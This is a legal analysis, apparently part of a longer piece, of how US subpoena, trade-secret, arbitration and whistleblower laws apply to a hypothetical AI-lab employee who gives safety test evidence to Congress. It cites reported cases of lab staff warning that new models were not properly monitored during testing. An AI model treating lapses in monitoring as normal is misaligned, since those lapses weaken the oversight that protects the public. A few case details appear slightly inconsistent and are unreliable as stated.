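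The company generally could not sue her for defamation over what she told the hearing, because the common law gives legislative witnesses an absolute privilege against such claims. The privilege is of limited help to her, because an employer that sues over a confidentiality agreement is usually complaining about true statements, which defamation law does not cover.

The best-known witness of this kind is Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook. She copied tens of thousands of pages of internal research and messages before she left in 2021, then gave material to the SEC, Congress and the *Wall Street Journal*. On 5 October 2021 she told a Senate Commerce subcommittee that Facebook knew its products harmed some teenagers and put profit ahead of their safety. At a hearing five days earlier, Facebook's head of safety had promised senators that the company would not retaliate against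 the whistleblower for speaking to the Senate. The promise did not cover copying documents or disclosing them to a newspaper, but Facebook did not sue Haugen.

William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter, testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 17 September 2024, after OpenAI had dropped most of its non-disparagement clauses. He told senators that for long periods, weaknesses in OpenAI's security would have let him or hundreds of other engineers bypass its access controls and steal its most advanced models, including GPT-4. A company could plausibly call that confidential information, which former staff still had a duty to protect. OpenAI is not known to have taken any action against him.

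These cases don't show that invited witnesses are legally safe. Facebook and OpenAI had strong reasons not to sue, since a lawsuit would have repeated the allegations and let the witness's lawyers demand more internal documents. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) similarly write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that OpenAI backed down in its dispute with Kokotajlo because of media coverage, and that the law offered him little.

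Dana therefore faces an awkward choice. If she briefs staff in private, her employer may never find out, but if it does, few people will be watching how it treats her. Her employer will certainly find out if she testifies in public, but suing her will then do it more harm. Haugen also had experienced lawyers and had filed complaints with the SEC about a publicly traded company, while Dana so far has no lawyer and no complaint that concerns harm to investors.

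### Why a contract does not excuse a witness from a subpoena

Congress can compel testimony, although the Constitution does not expressly authorise it to do so. Justia's *Congressional Investigations* explains that the British Parliament and the colonial assemblies had often used such a power, and that the House claimed it as early as 1792, when it investigated a military defeat. The Supreme Court accepts that Congress needs the power in order to legislate. A person who receives a valid subpoena must therefore comply unless a privilege or another legal justification excuses her.

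A witness who wilfully refuses to comply can go to prison for one to twelve months under a statute first enacted in 1857. Each chamber can also arrest a person who obstructs its work, though neither appears to have done so since the 1930s. Garvey (2017) explains in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* that Congress may use contempt to force a witness to comply, to punish her or to remove the obstruction.

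Dana's employer cannot release her from these duties, because a private contract cannot give anyone permission to commit a crime. If it could, any company could hide its affairs from Congress by having its staff sign a form. A confidentiality agreement is not a privilege, and committees do not consider themselves bound even by attorney-client privilege, which courts created long before modern confidentiality agreements existed. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Protecting Sensitive Data During Congressional Inquiries*, each committee decides for itself which court-created privileges to recognise. The Supreme Court remarked in 2020 that people who receive congressional subpoenas have "long been understood" to keep these privileges, but the Congressional Research Service doubts that the remark legally obliges committees to honour them.

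Most well-drafted agreements permit disclosures that the law requires. They often require the employee to notify the company first so that it can negotiate with the legislative committee about what she will hand over, but the company also learns from this notice who is about to testify.

### Asking for a subpoena

For the same reason, some willing witnesses ask the committee to subpoena them. People in Washington call this a "friendly" subpoena. The witness gives the same evidence she would have given by invitation, but if her former employer sues, she can reply that she had no lawful choice.

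Dana has already lost part of this advantage, because a subpoena next month would cover her future testimony but would not excuse the summary she sent last week. She would have done better to hire a lawyer first. The lawyer could have told the staff in general terms that a client had relevant evidence about a safety test, without revealing the result, and asked whether the committee would subpoena it.

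The committee might have refused. In the Senate, only the Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee and its investigations subcommittee let the chair issue a subpoena without the consent of the ranking member, the minority party's most senior member, so Dana would probably need support from both parties. Most House committees let the chair act alone, usually after notifying or consulting the ranking member, so the minority party there can do little more than request a subpoena.

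In August 2026, House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions and called for AI chief executives to testify under oath. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could make that happen. On 29 October, twenty House Democrats wrote to OpenAI about the three dismissed researchers. They asked what the three had shared and with whom, and whether the company had fired anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies.

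The October letter also shows why legislators want to hear from employees. According to Constantin, its signatories complained that OpenAI's reply to earlier questions had left out that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. An insider could have told Congress about those warnings when OpenAI did not. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court gave much the same reason for upholding the power to compel testimony, writing that volunteered information "is not always accurate or complete".

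A committee can also use a subpoena to take a deposition, a formal interview normally held under oath and in private. Almost all standing committees of the House currently have this power, and their lawyers can question a witness without any member present. Under the House Oversight Committee's rules, the witness can bring her own lawyer but lawyers for anyone else are excluded, so her employer could not send one to listen. This might be Dana's best route, since she would be legally compelled to answer and would have a fair amount of privacy. Several Senate committees, including Commerce, appear to have deposition powers too, but the Congressional Research Service does not list the Judiciary Committee among them.

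### What a subpoena does not cover

A subpoena protects a witness only for the answers and documents it requires. If the committee demanded the results of one test and Dana added a folder about her employer's next model, the subpoena wouldn't cover the folder, because she volunteered it. Her lawyer would want the subpoena to describe the relevant material fairly precisely, and committee staff to ask for anything else Dana thought they needed.

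Dana's employer might try to stop her before she complied with a congressional subpoena. Someone who receives such a subpoena normally cannot challenge it in court until Congress tries to enforce it. But courts have been more willing to hear a suit when a third party, such as a bank, holds someone else's records and the owner wants to block their release. The company could try the same approach, arguing that Dana merely holds its files. She would answer that she is a witness with her own knowledge, an argument that would be strongest if the committee wanted her testimony and not her documents.

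An employee who took files might also fear prosecution for theft of trade secrets. The Fifth Amendment lets her refuse to give testimony that could help convict her. A committee can then vote by two-thirds to ask a court for an order that makes her testify but bars prosecutors from using the testimony against her. Her employer could still sue her for damages for taking the files.

### Sarah Wynn-Williams and the arbitration order

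Meta took Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, to arbitration rather than filing a public lawsuit. It began the proceedings on 7 March 2025, according to PPC Land's *Meta faces federal suit*, in the same week that her memoir, *Careless People*, was due in American bookshops. Within days, an emergency arbitrator issued an interim order that barred her from promoting the book or disparaging the company.

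On 9 April she nevertheless testified before a Senate Judiciary subcommittee. She accused Meta of working with the Chinese government on censorship tools and misleading Congress about it, and the company denied her account. The order could not prevent the subcommittee from hearing her, because an arbitrator's authority comes from an agreement between the parties and the Senate had not signed one. But an arbitrator can make a witness pay a penalty afterwards, and according to PPC Land, she faced one of $50,000 each time she spoke.

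Despite her testimony, the order still restricted her in June 2026, when she sued Meta in a federal court in San Francisco. Her lawyers' announcement, Selendy Gay's *Meta Sued Over Surveillance and Gag Order Silencing Whistleblower Sarah Wynn-Williams* (2026), calls the arbitration retaliatory and reports that she asked the court to halt it and cancel the interim order. Meta replied at an August hearing that she had agreed to arbitrate such disputes when she accepted a $780,000 payout, according to Law360's *Facebook Whistleblower Fights For Right To Promote Memoir*.

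She also argues that Meta violated her First Amendment rights by going to an arbitrator, according to Law360's *Facebook's Ex-Policy Director Sues Meta Over Gag Order*. This argument is difficult to win because the First Amendment, which protects free speech and the right to petition the government, restricts only the government. Meta is a private company, and courts have generally treated private arbitrators as private parties too.

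Wynn-Williams could reply that a court enforcing the order is part of the government. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), where newspapers had promised a source anonymity and then named him, the Supreme Court agreed that a court's enforcement of a promise counts as government action. But it still let the source sue, because the law that holds people to their promises applies to everyone and does not single out speech. She would have to explain why a promise not to criticise Meta deserves different treatment.

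If Dana's employment papers contain an arbitration clause, her employer could follow Meta's example and seek an emergency order in a private hearing within days of discovering the summary, before she had found a lawyer. Such an order would make it riskier for her to accept any later invitation from the committee. It would not entitle her to ignore a subpoena, which gives her another reason to request one.

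### When an employer's threat becomes a crime

Two federal criminal laws limit what a company can do to stop a witness. The first, 18 U.S.C. 1505, forbids obstructing a congressional inquiry corruptly or by threats, and carries up to five years in prison. The second, 18 U.S.C. 1512, covers witness tampering and forbids using threats, intimidation or corrupt persuasion to prevent testimony in an official proceeding, including one before Congress. It carries up to 20 years.

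These laws apply to private individuals, and neither exempts employers. In 2019 a jury convicted Roger Stone, a political adviser to Donald Trump, under both, partly for pressing an acquaintance not to testify truthfully before the House Intelligence Committee. Trump later pardoned him.

Section 1505, however, protects an inquiry that Congress is already conducting, so it probably would not apply if no committee was looking into AI safety when a manager warned Dana to stay silent. Section 1512 does not require a proceeding to have begun, but the Supreme Court held in *Arthur Andersen v. United States* (2005) that a person accused of corrupt persuasion must at least have had a particular proceeding in mind. A general warning to all staff about confidentiality would not meet that test.

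The content of the threat matters too. A manager who told Dana to ignore a subpoena or lose her job would run a serious risk of prosecution. Sending her a letter that cited her contract and threatened to sue would be much harder to prosecute, because the company may honestly believe it has a claim, and federal law expressly exempts genuine legal services from these provisions. The lawyer's letter is also the more common threat, and it may silence an employee just as effectively.

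Neither law gives Dana a way to sue her employer. A committee that suspects obstruction can refer the matter to the Justice Department, which decides whether to prosecute. A company that fires a witness after she testifies has not prevented her testimony. Retaliating against a witness is a separate federal crime, but for witnesses who appeared before Congress it covers only injury and property damage, not the loss of a job. Dana would need an anti-retaliation law to protect her from being fired.

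### What a committee may do with the material

Once a committee has an employee's evidence, it can use it to question the company or draft a bill, and it can pass the evidence to a regulator or publish it. The committee is not bound by her confidentiality agreement because it never signed it. Staff may promise to protect her identity, and they usually have good reason to keep that promise because they want other sources to come forward. But a court would be very unlikely to enforce the promise against the committee.

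Formal rules protect some of the material. The committee normally needs a majority vote to release testimony or confidential documents received in a closed session. House rules for depositions require the chair and the ranking member to consult before releasing a transcript, and the full committee settles any disagreement. These rules may not cover an unsolicited summary emailed to an aide. The Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request records from federal agencies, does not apply to Congress, so a competitor could not use it to obtain the summary.

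The Speech or Debate Clause protects members who put a company's secrets into a hearing record or a committee report. The protection is weaker for activities less closely tied to legislative work. In *Hutchinson v. Proxmire* (1979), the Supreme Court allowed a scientist to sue a senator over a press release and newsletters that mocked his research, although the senator could safely say the same things in the Senate. A member who posted Dana's summary on social media might therefore face a lawsuit, while a committee that printed it in an official report would not.

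Publication would increase Dana's risk. If the summary did contain a trade secret, the secret would lose its value as soon as competitors could read it. The company could not recover the loss from the committee, so Dana would be the obvious person to sue. Before she sends her evidence, she should ask how the staff intend to use it and mark the document confidential, though the marking would not bind them.

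### Jacob Coxon and the New York City Council

Legislatures below Congress have also begun to invite AI employees. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 after four months as a researcher and gave up his equity, according to Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. He wrote on X that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Dozens of members of Congress then called for action. BNN Bloomberg's *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026) describes the response as broader than the reaction to earlier warnings from Anthropic and OpenAI staff.

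On 5 October he testified before the New York City Council at the request of its Speaker, Julie Menin. He told members that humanity was more likely than not to lose control of AI if it stayed on its current path, and described a culture in which companies broke things and fixed them later (ABC News, *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council*, 2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind also testified. Menin had encouraged current and former staff to come forward "either on the record or confidentially" (Chen, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight*, 2026).

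The Council put more pressure on the companies than on the whistleblowers. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed to send representatives after Menin's office warned that it could subpoena them, and that the Council subpoenaed SpaceX's AI unit, which had not responded to its requests.

Coxon's reported testimony consisted mostly of opinions and forecasts, so Anthropic would have had little to object to under a confidentiality agreement. This made his appearance safer but gave legislators less to check. One senior House Democrat told Solender anonymously that he thought Coxon was wrong and that people who made such extreme predictions usually damaged their credibility. Dana's test result, by contrast, could persuade a sceptic, but her agreement forbids her to share it.

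She would gain little by taking her concerns to the New York City Council instead of Congress. The federal laws on obstructing Congress and tampering with its witnesses do not cover city council hearings. A council subpoena would also be hard to enforce against someone who lives in California, whereas Congress can summon a witness from anywhere in the country. If she accepted Menin's invitation, she would again be volunteering confidential information.

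## When trade secrets and internal documents may be handed over

Congress has written one exception for employees who take company secrets to the government. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives them immunity from trade secret claims, but only if they suspect that someone has broken the law, and Dana does not suspect this. The exception includes disclosures to local officials, so it could apply to a city councillor as well as a senator.

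### Is a Senate aide a government official?

Section 1833(b) of the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure* provides the immunity. To qualify, a person must disclose the trade secret "in confidence" to an attorney or a federal, state or local government official, and "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law".

A senator is a government official in any ordinary sense. The Act therefore avoids the problem with company policies that permit reports to a "government agency", a term that may not include Congress. An aide is a slightly harder case because "official" might mean only someone who holds an office. But the Act also covers indirect disclosures, and writing to a senator's staff seems to be one.

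Both Dana and her employer can draw on the section's history. Before 2016, it excused reports only to a government body with "lawful authority with respect to that violation", which suited police and regulators better than legislators. Congress dropped that condition, which supports Dana. However, the Senate Judiciary Committee's report on the bill, quoted in Whistleblowers Blog's *Whistleblowers Win Big in the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2016), described the immunity as protecting people who disclose secrets "to law enforcement in confidence". Her employer could argue that Congress was thinking of investigators. Dana has the better argument, since judges normally give a law's text more weight than a committee's description of it, but no court appears to have decided the question.

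It is less clear that telling a committee counts as disclosing a secret "in confidence". Peter Menell, a law professor at Berkeley, argues in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Misconstruing Whistleblower Immunity Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2017) that Congress limited the immunity to "trusted intermediaries", meaning attorneys and officials who have a legal duty to protect trade secrets. A committee that can publish whatever it receives does not fit this description well. A court would probably consider how the employee sent the material, not what the committee later did with it, which is a good reason to mark it confidential. A private email to staff or a closed deposition could then qualify, but testimony at a public hearing could not, because competitors can hear it.

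### A danger is not a suspected violation

Dana's main difficulty is the Act's purpose requirement. She would not have to prove that her employer had broken a law, but she would have to suspect that it had, and she thinks only that its model is dangerous. Even the Government Accountability Project, a non-profit that represents whistleblowers and welcomed the immunity, described it in *President Signs "Defend Trade Secrets Act"* (2016) as a safeguard for people who lawfully disclose trade secrets "to report illegality".

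The immunity fits concerns about discrimination better. In *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, the legal scholar Sonia Katyal proposes that whistleblower protection could help expose biased algorithms that companies keep secret. An employee who suspects that a hiring algorithm illegally rejects women can report that as a suspected violation of law. Blake Lemoine could have said that the documents he gave to a senator's office also reported a suspected violation.

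The word "solely" also causes problems for people who go to a legislature. An employee may write to a senator to ask for a new law rather than enforcement of an existing one. If Dana's summary urged the committee to close a gap in the law, her employer could quote it as evidence that she did not suspect a violation. If an employee suspected a violation but also wanted a new law, the company could argue that the second purpose disqualifies her. A judge might well reject such a strict reading, since it would exclude many of the people who contact Congress.

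The Act separately protects a person who discloses trade secrets in a document filed under seal in "a lawsuit or other proceeding", and this part does not mention a suspected violation. Dana could argue that a committee's inquiry is a proceeding, but the argument is weak because the section's heading refers to a "court filing" and committees do not normally receive evidence under seal.

An older defence might help Dana more. The *Restatement (Third) of Unfair Competition*, another summary of American case law, recognises a privilege to disclose trade secrets in some circumstances, such as when the information is relevant to public health or safety. The privilege can apply even if nobody has broken a law. But as Menell explains, it depends on the nature of the information, the purpose of the disclosure and how the person obtained the secret, so employees could not predict whether it would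 protect them. Congress created the immunity partly to remove that uncertainty, which Dana would face if she relied on the privilege.

An employee who reveals a trade secret to warn the Senate has less reason to fear prosecution. The main federal crime of trade secret theft, which carries up to ten years in prison, requires an intent to use the secret for the economic benefit of someone other than its owner, and a warning to the Senate provides no such benefit.

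### Immunity that does not always stop a lawsuit

Even an employee who meets every condition may need a long lawsuit to prove it. The U.S. District Court for the District of Massachusetts issued the first reported decision on the immunity in *Unum Group v. Loftus* (2016). Lawyers for Unum, an insurer, had interviewed Timothy Loftus, a director of disability benefits, during an internal investigation into how the company handled claims. Four days later, on a Sunday, cameras filmed him leaving the office with two boxes and a briefcase. He came back on Tuesday evening and left with a shopping bag full of documents, and on Thursday he took his company laptop, which he kept for almost four weeks.

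Unum sued Loftus, who asked the judge to dismiss the trade secret claims because he had given the documents to his lawyer. The judge refused. He treated the immunity as a defence that Loftus would have to support with facts, and it was not yet clear what Loftus had taken, whether he had any other use for it, or which violation of law he suspected.

Menell thinks this defeated the purpose of the Act, since an immunity is supposed to spare people the cost of a lawsuit. He thinks that once an employee swears that he disclosed the documents only to an attorney or an official and only for the permitted purpose, the company should need concrete evidence to continue its suit. He is probably right about what Congress wanted. Senator Grassley, who sponsored the provision with Senator Patrick Leahy, said it would ensure that whistleblowers "won't be slapped with allegations of trade secret theft".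 But the judge had some reason for caution, because Loftus had removed an unknown quantity of documents that probably included customers' health records. Under Menell's rule, his sworn statement might have been enough to end the claim.

An employee first won immunity under the Defend Trade Secrets Act in March 2018, in *Christian v. Lannett*. According to Winston & Strawn's *Immunity Granted for First Time under Defend Trade Secrets Act* (2018), a dismissed manager had sued her former employer for discrimination, and the employer counterclaimed that she had kept trade secrets and shown some of them to her attorney. The court dismissed the counterclaim. *Defend Trade Secrets Act First Claim Tossed Based on Whistleblower Immunity* (2018) attributes part of the difference between this case and Unum's suit against Loftus to who sued first. Unum sued first, so the judge had to work from its account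 of events, and Loftus had not filed a case that would explain why he needed the documents.

Filing a case does not always protect an employee from a trade secret claim. The cement company Argos sued a man named Young, who had given its documents to an attorney who then brought a whistleblower action for him. The judge let the trade secret claim continue because Argos alleged that much of what Young took had nothing to do with that action, as Mondaq's *Defend Trade Secrets Act Update Court Addresses Immunity Defense* reports. Temple Law School's *Seven Steps to Address Trade Secret Misappropriation by Whistleblowers*, which advises companies, reports four decisions on the immunity, in which only the manager in *Christian* established it at the outset. Its first advice is to sue before the employee does. Dana could hardly file first, since she has nothing to sue over until her employer punishes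 her.

### Claims that the immunity does not cover

The immunity applies only to claims under trade secret law, so a company can avoid it by suing for something else. In *Unum*, the judge ordered Loftus and his lawyer to deliver the documents to the court, destroy their copies and give nothing to anyone else without permission. He based the order entirely on conversion, the wrongful taking or keeping of another person's property. Loftus also had to state under oath whether anyone else had received the documents. A similar order against Dana would force her to tell her employer about the committee.

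When BofI Federal Bank in San Diego sued Charles Matthew Erhart, an internal auditor who had reported it to its regulators, it brought eight claims, including breach of contract, conversion and computer misuse, but no trade secret claim. In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California cut back the conversion claim and some others because California's trade secret law displaces certain overlapping claims. But the contract claim went to trial, and Dana's employer would probably start with a contract claim too.

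The Act also leaves computer crime laws in force, and gives "unlawful access of material by unauthorized means" as an example of conduct it does not excuse. The federal computer crime law is unlikely to be a problem for Dana if she opened only files she had permission to open. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that a person with such permission does not violate that law merely because her purpose is improper. California's Penal Code section 502 is broader, because it can apply to a person who copies data without permission even if she was allowed to use the computer.

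It is unclear whether the immunity covers taking a secret as well as disclosing it, a question the law firm Pepper Hamilton (2019) raised with employers. The text mentions only disclosure, but trade secret law also forbids acquiring a secret by improper means. An employee who copies files for a senator might therefore be immune from liability for sending them but not for copying them. A court might avoid this reading because it would make the immunity nearly useless for documents, but the wording allows it.

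Government secrecy rules also apply, because some AI developers work for defence and intelligence agencies. An employee who sends classified information to an aide who lacks a security clearance may commit a crime. If a file contains export-controlled technology, showing it to a foreign national can count as an export, even inside the United States. Sending it to an American aide in Washington would not be an export, but Dana cannot control who sees it next.

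### The notice in the employment contract

Dana may already have read about the immunity, because the Act requires employers to describe it in any agreement with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs trade secrets or other confidential information. The agreement can instead refer to a separate policy on reporting suspected violations. The rule covers agreements signed or updated after 11 May 2016, so it applies to practically everyone at an AI developer.

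A company that leaves the notice out cannot recover additional damages or its legal fees from that employee in a federal trade secret case, but it can still sue her for ordinary damages and ask for an injunction. The omission also does not cancel the confidentiality agreement. If the company does include a notice but only copies the statute, it has promised her immunity under trade secret law but has not agreed to give up its contract claim.

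### How courts judge copied documents

When an employee has copied company documents, courts must decide how far whistleblower laws excuse the copying. The question arises when the company sues her, or when she sues over her dismissal and the company says it fired her for taking its files. Judges consider much the same facts in both cases.

Kathy Niswander, a claims manager, joined a lawsuit accusing Cincinnati Insurance, her employer, of paying women less. When her lawyers asked for any relevant documents, she also sent them confidential claim files that had nothing to do with pay, and the company fired her. In *Niswander v. Cincinnati Insurance* (2008), the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit weighed six factors, which Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008) lists: how she obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained,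 why she sent them, how broad the company's privacy policy was, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. At most the first two factors favoured her, and she lost. Sending irrelevant documents was not protected, even though she sent them only to her own lawyers.

Judges are more sympathetic to an employee who came across documents in her ordinary work than to one who went looking for them. In *O'Day v. McDonnell Douglas Helicopter* (1996), an employee searched his supervisor's office on the evening he was refused a promotion, copied a list ranking staff for layoffs, and later showed it to a colleague who was due to lose his job. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California, called this a serious breach of trust and held that the law did not protect it.

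The amount of material an employee takes also matters. In *Cafasso v. General Dynamics* (2011), a former employee had copied almost eleven gigabytes of files, looking only at their names, before she sued under the False Claims Act, which lets private individuals sue over fraud against the government. The Ninth Circuit saw "some merit" in an exception to confidentiality agreements for whistleblowers, but did not decide whether to adopt one. The court said that anyone relying on such an exception would have to show why taking the documents was "reasonably necessary", and that copying tens of thousands of pages unread did not meet that standard.

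In *Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2017), the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California applied that test to each thing Erhart had done with the bank's information. He had given some of it to two federal regulators, and the judge held that, taking his evidence at its strongest, the bank could not enforce its confidentiality agreement against those reports. He had also emailed files to himself, copied others to a portable drive, and sent his mother a spreadsheet containing customers' social security numbers. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether he had needed the files, and whether he had sent the spreadsheet because he reasonably feared that the bank would destroy evidence. She would not have excused a leak to the press, but the bank had not shown that there was one.

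Other judges have been stricter. In *JDS Uniphase v. Jennings* (2007), which the district court cites, a judge in Virginia applied California law and held that whistleblower protection does not let employees "pilfer a wheelbarrow full of an employer's proprietary documents". California's main whistleblower statute also has an exception for trade secrets, which could help an employer.

*Erhart v. Bofi Holding Inc* (2023), the same court's order refusing the bank a new trial, records that a jury in 2022 rejected all six of the bank's remaining claims and awarded Erhart $1.5 million for retaliation and defamation, about seven years after the lawsuits began. His defences against the bank did not stop its chief executive, Gregory Garrabrants, from suing him separately in a state court over some of the same documents, which contained Garrabrants's own personal information. According to Proskauer's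 *Garrabrants v. Erhart* (2024), a jury awarded Garrabrants $1,502, and the judge added more than $1.3 million for his legal fees. An appeals court reversed the judgment in 2023 because the jury had received faulty instructions.

All of these employees alleged that their employer had broken a law, and none of the decisions concerned documents sent to a legislature. Dana would therefore have to persuade a judge to extend the exception to legislators and to employees who have not alleged wrongdoing. The first extension is probably easier, since some federal whistleblower laws name Congress alongside regulators. The second would be harder because she would have to show that she reasonably needed a document to support an allegation of wrongdoing, and she has not made one.

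### A description, a report or the whole archive

Dana would take the least risk by describing the test from memory. Her employer could not accuse her of copying files or keeping its property. It could still sue for breach of contract, and for disclosing a trade secret if the result is one. She could weaken the trade secret claim by leaving out hazardous details and anything a competitor would want. The summary she sent is close to this, provided she did not paste in passages from internal documents. But the company can deny her account, and the committee would have only her word.

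If she sent the internal report on the test, the staff would have something to check. The factors from *Niswander* would mostly favour her, because she received the report as part of her job, it concerns exactly the danger she is warning about, and she sent it to a few people in confidence. But her employer could add claims for conversion and for copying data without permission, and it would point out that she could have told the staff the report existed and let them request or subpoena it. She could answer that better if she had good reason to think the company was about to delete the report. She could also remove the pages the committee did not need, since a judge is likely to ask whether a shorter document would have been enough.

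Sending the whole test archive would be a serious mistake. It might contain thousands of the model's answers, the code that produced them, details of unreleased systems and perhaps users' private conversations. Dana could not have read it all, so she would be in much the same position as the employee in *Cafasso*. Users or colleagues whose information was in the files might sue her, as Garrabrants sued Erhart. If the model had produced instructions for a weapon, she would have emailed them to the Senate. A committee that needs the archive can subpoena the company for it, and Dana could describe it from memory well enough for the staff to know what to ask for.

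## Federal laws against retaliation

Dana's employer can dismiss her for sending even a little information to the Senate unless a law forbids it. The United States has no general whistleblower law for private employees. LawAI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains that Congress has instead protected them only in particular industries and on particular subjects. One law, for example, protects railway workers who report safety violations, and another protects food workers. AI workers have no such law yet, although a bill is pending.

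Dana therefore has to look for a law that Congress wrote for some other purpose. She needs to know whether it covers her, whether it lets her report a danger that breaks no law, whether she may report to Congress, and what she would get if she won.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the energy company Enron collapsed in an accounting fraud. The act's main protection for whistleblowers, 18 U.S.C. § 1514A, covers employees of any company with securities registered under section 12 of the Securities Exchange Act, which includes companies listed on a US stock exchange. It also covers employees of companies that must file reports with the SEC for another reason, such as having sold bonds to the public, and employees of subsidiaries whose results appear in a covered company's consolidated accounts.

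In *Lawson v. FMR* (2014), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the Act also protects employees of a public company's private contractors. The two plaintiffs had worked for private firms that advised and managed Fidelity's mutual funds, and they said their employers had retaliated against them for reporting suspected fraud. The funds had no employees of their own, so a law covering only a fund's own staff would have protected nobody.

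OpenAI is private but supplies models to Microsoft, so one of its researchers might try to rely on *Lawson*. She would probably fail if her complaint concerned only OpenAI. In *Gibney v. Evolution Marketing Research* (2014), an employee of a private firm complained that it was overcharging its publicly traded client, the drug company Merck. A federal judge in Pennsylvania held that the Act did not apply because the contractor, not Merck, had allegedly committed the fraud.

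The Act also protects only certain reports. The employee must reasonably believe that the conduct she reports is mail, wire, bank or securities fraud, or that it violates an SEC rule or a federal law against defrauding shareholders. A report that a model is dangerous does not qualify on that basis alone.

An employee of a listed developer might still be able to argue that the company misled investors about the danger. In 2018 Google discovered that a bug in its social network, Google+, had exposed the private data of hundreds of thousands of users. It kept quiet and told investors in its next two quarterly reports that its risks had not materially changed. In *In re Alphabet Securities Litigation* (2021), the Ninth Circuit let shareholders sue over the omission. Dana could make a similar argument if her employer were listed and had reassured investors about its models after seeing her test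 result. She would not have to cite the right statute, but she would have to believe that the company was misleading investors when she wrote to the committee. A summary that mentioned only the danger would be poor evidence that she believed this.

The two Meta researchers who helped the Senate Judiciary Committee would face the same problem under this Act. Meta is publicly traded and the Act protects reports to a congressional committee, but harm to children is not fraud. The researchers would need to show that they thought Meta had misled investors or committed another type of fraud listed in the Act. Frances Haugen's complaints to the SEC similarly alleged that Facebook had misled its investors about what it knew.

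The permitted recipients include "any Member of Congress or any committee of Congress", federal regulators and the employee's own supervisors. The Act doesn't mention staff, but committees rely on staff to handle their correspondence, so a court would probably treat an email to committee staff as a report to the committee. A court might extend the same reasoning to an aide in a senator's personal office, but that is less certain.

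An employee who suffers retaliation must complain to the Labor Department within 180 days. If the department has not issued a final decision 180 days after she complains, she can take the case to a federal court and ask for a jury. If she wins, she is entitled to reinstatement, back pay with interest, and compensation for other losses, including legal fees. The U.S. Code also entitles her to "all relief necessary to make the employee whole", which might include shares that would have vested if she had kept her job. An employer can't make her waive these rights in advance or force the dispute into arbitration.

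### The Dodd-Frank Act

The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 is more generous than Sarbanes-Oxley, and it applies to private employers as well as listed ones. Private companies can also defraud investors, as the SEC alleged in its 2018 case against the blood-testing company Theranos. But the Act protects an employee only if she has reported a possible violation of securities law to the SEC.

Paul Somers, a vice president at Digital Realty, told senior managers that he suspected violations of securities law, and the company dismissed him before he had told the SEC. In *Digital Realty v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held unanimously that he could not sue for retaliation under the Dodd-Frank Act, which defines a whistleblower as someone who reports to the SEC. A person who writes only to Congress doesn't meet that definition either.

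An employee can avoid the problem by writing to the SEC first. The Act then also protects her for other disclosures that Sarbanes-Oxley covers, such as a report of shareholder fraud to a congressional committee. This works well at a listed company, but Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't normally apply at a private one. An employee there would be protected for her report to the SEC but probably not for her report to Congress, and her employer could claim that it fired her for reporting to Congress.

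Someone who qualifies can sue in federal court, generally within six years, without first going to the Labor Department. She can recover her job, twice her lost pay with interest, and her legal costs. But Congress did not protect Dodd-Frank claims from arbitration as it did Sarbanes-Oxley claims. In *Khazin v. TD Ameritrade* (2014), a federal appeals court therefore held that an employer could send a Dodd-Frank retaliation claim to a private arbitrator.

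### The federal contractor laws

Two nearly identical laws protect employees of federal contractors, subcontractors and grant recipients from retaliation. *Contractor employees* (10 U.S.C. 4701) applies to contracts and grants from the Defense Department and NASA. *Enhancement of contractor protection from reprisal* (41 U.S.C. 4712) covers the remaining federal agencies. Neither law requires the employee to work on the contract.

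These laws suit an AI safety researcher better than the securities laws do, because they let an employee report "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". She can also report gross mismanagement of a federal contract, a gross waste of federal funds, or an abuse of authority or violation of law related to a federal contract.

Neither law requires the danger to be related to a federal contract. Congress mentioned contracts or federal money in each of the other grounds but not in this one, and the defence law lists the danger in its own subparagraph. On a literal reading, a researcher whose employer sells chatbots to the Department of Agriculture could warn Congress about an unrelated model.

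Her employer would reply that Congress was regulating contractors and can't have meant to protect every warning by a contractor's employee. A judge might find that persuasive, since almost every large American company sells something to the government. The literal reading still seems better to me than one that adds words to the statute, but no leading decision settles the point.

Dana would also have to show that the danger was substantial and specific. Congress took that phrase from the law that protects federal employees, and judges have interpreted it mostly in cases under that law. In *Chambers v. Department of the Interior* (2010), the head of the US Park Police had told a newspaper that staff shortages were making parks and roads less safe. The federal appeals court that hears such cases considered how likely the harm was, how soon it might happen and how serious it would be. Sayidali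 and colleagues point out that courts have not required an imminent catastrophe.

Dana could make a strong case that the danger is serious if her test showed that the model can help someone build a weapon. Her employer would probably focus on how likely the harm is and how soon it could happen, especially if it had not released the model and said it never would without fixing the problem. A general fear that AI will end badly, like the one Jacob Coxon described to the New York City Council, would be unlikely to count as specific.

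Both laws permit disclosures to "a Member of Congress or a representative of a committee of Congress", which fits Dana's email to committee staff almost exactly. Blake Lemoine delivered his documents to a senator's office, so he would have had to argue that an aide was receiving them for the senator. Neither law lists journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

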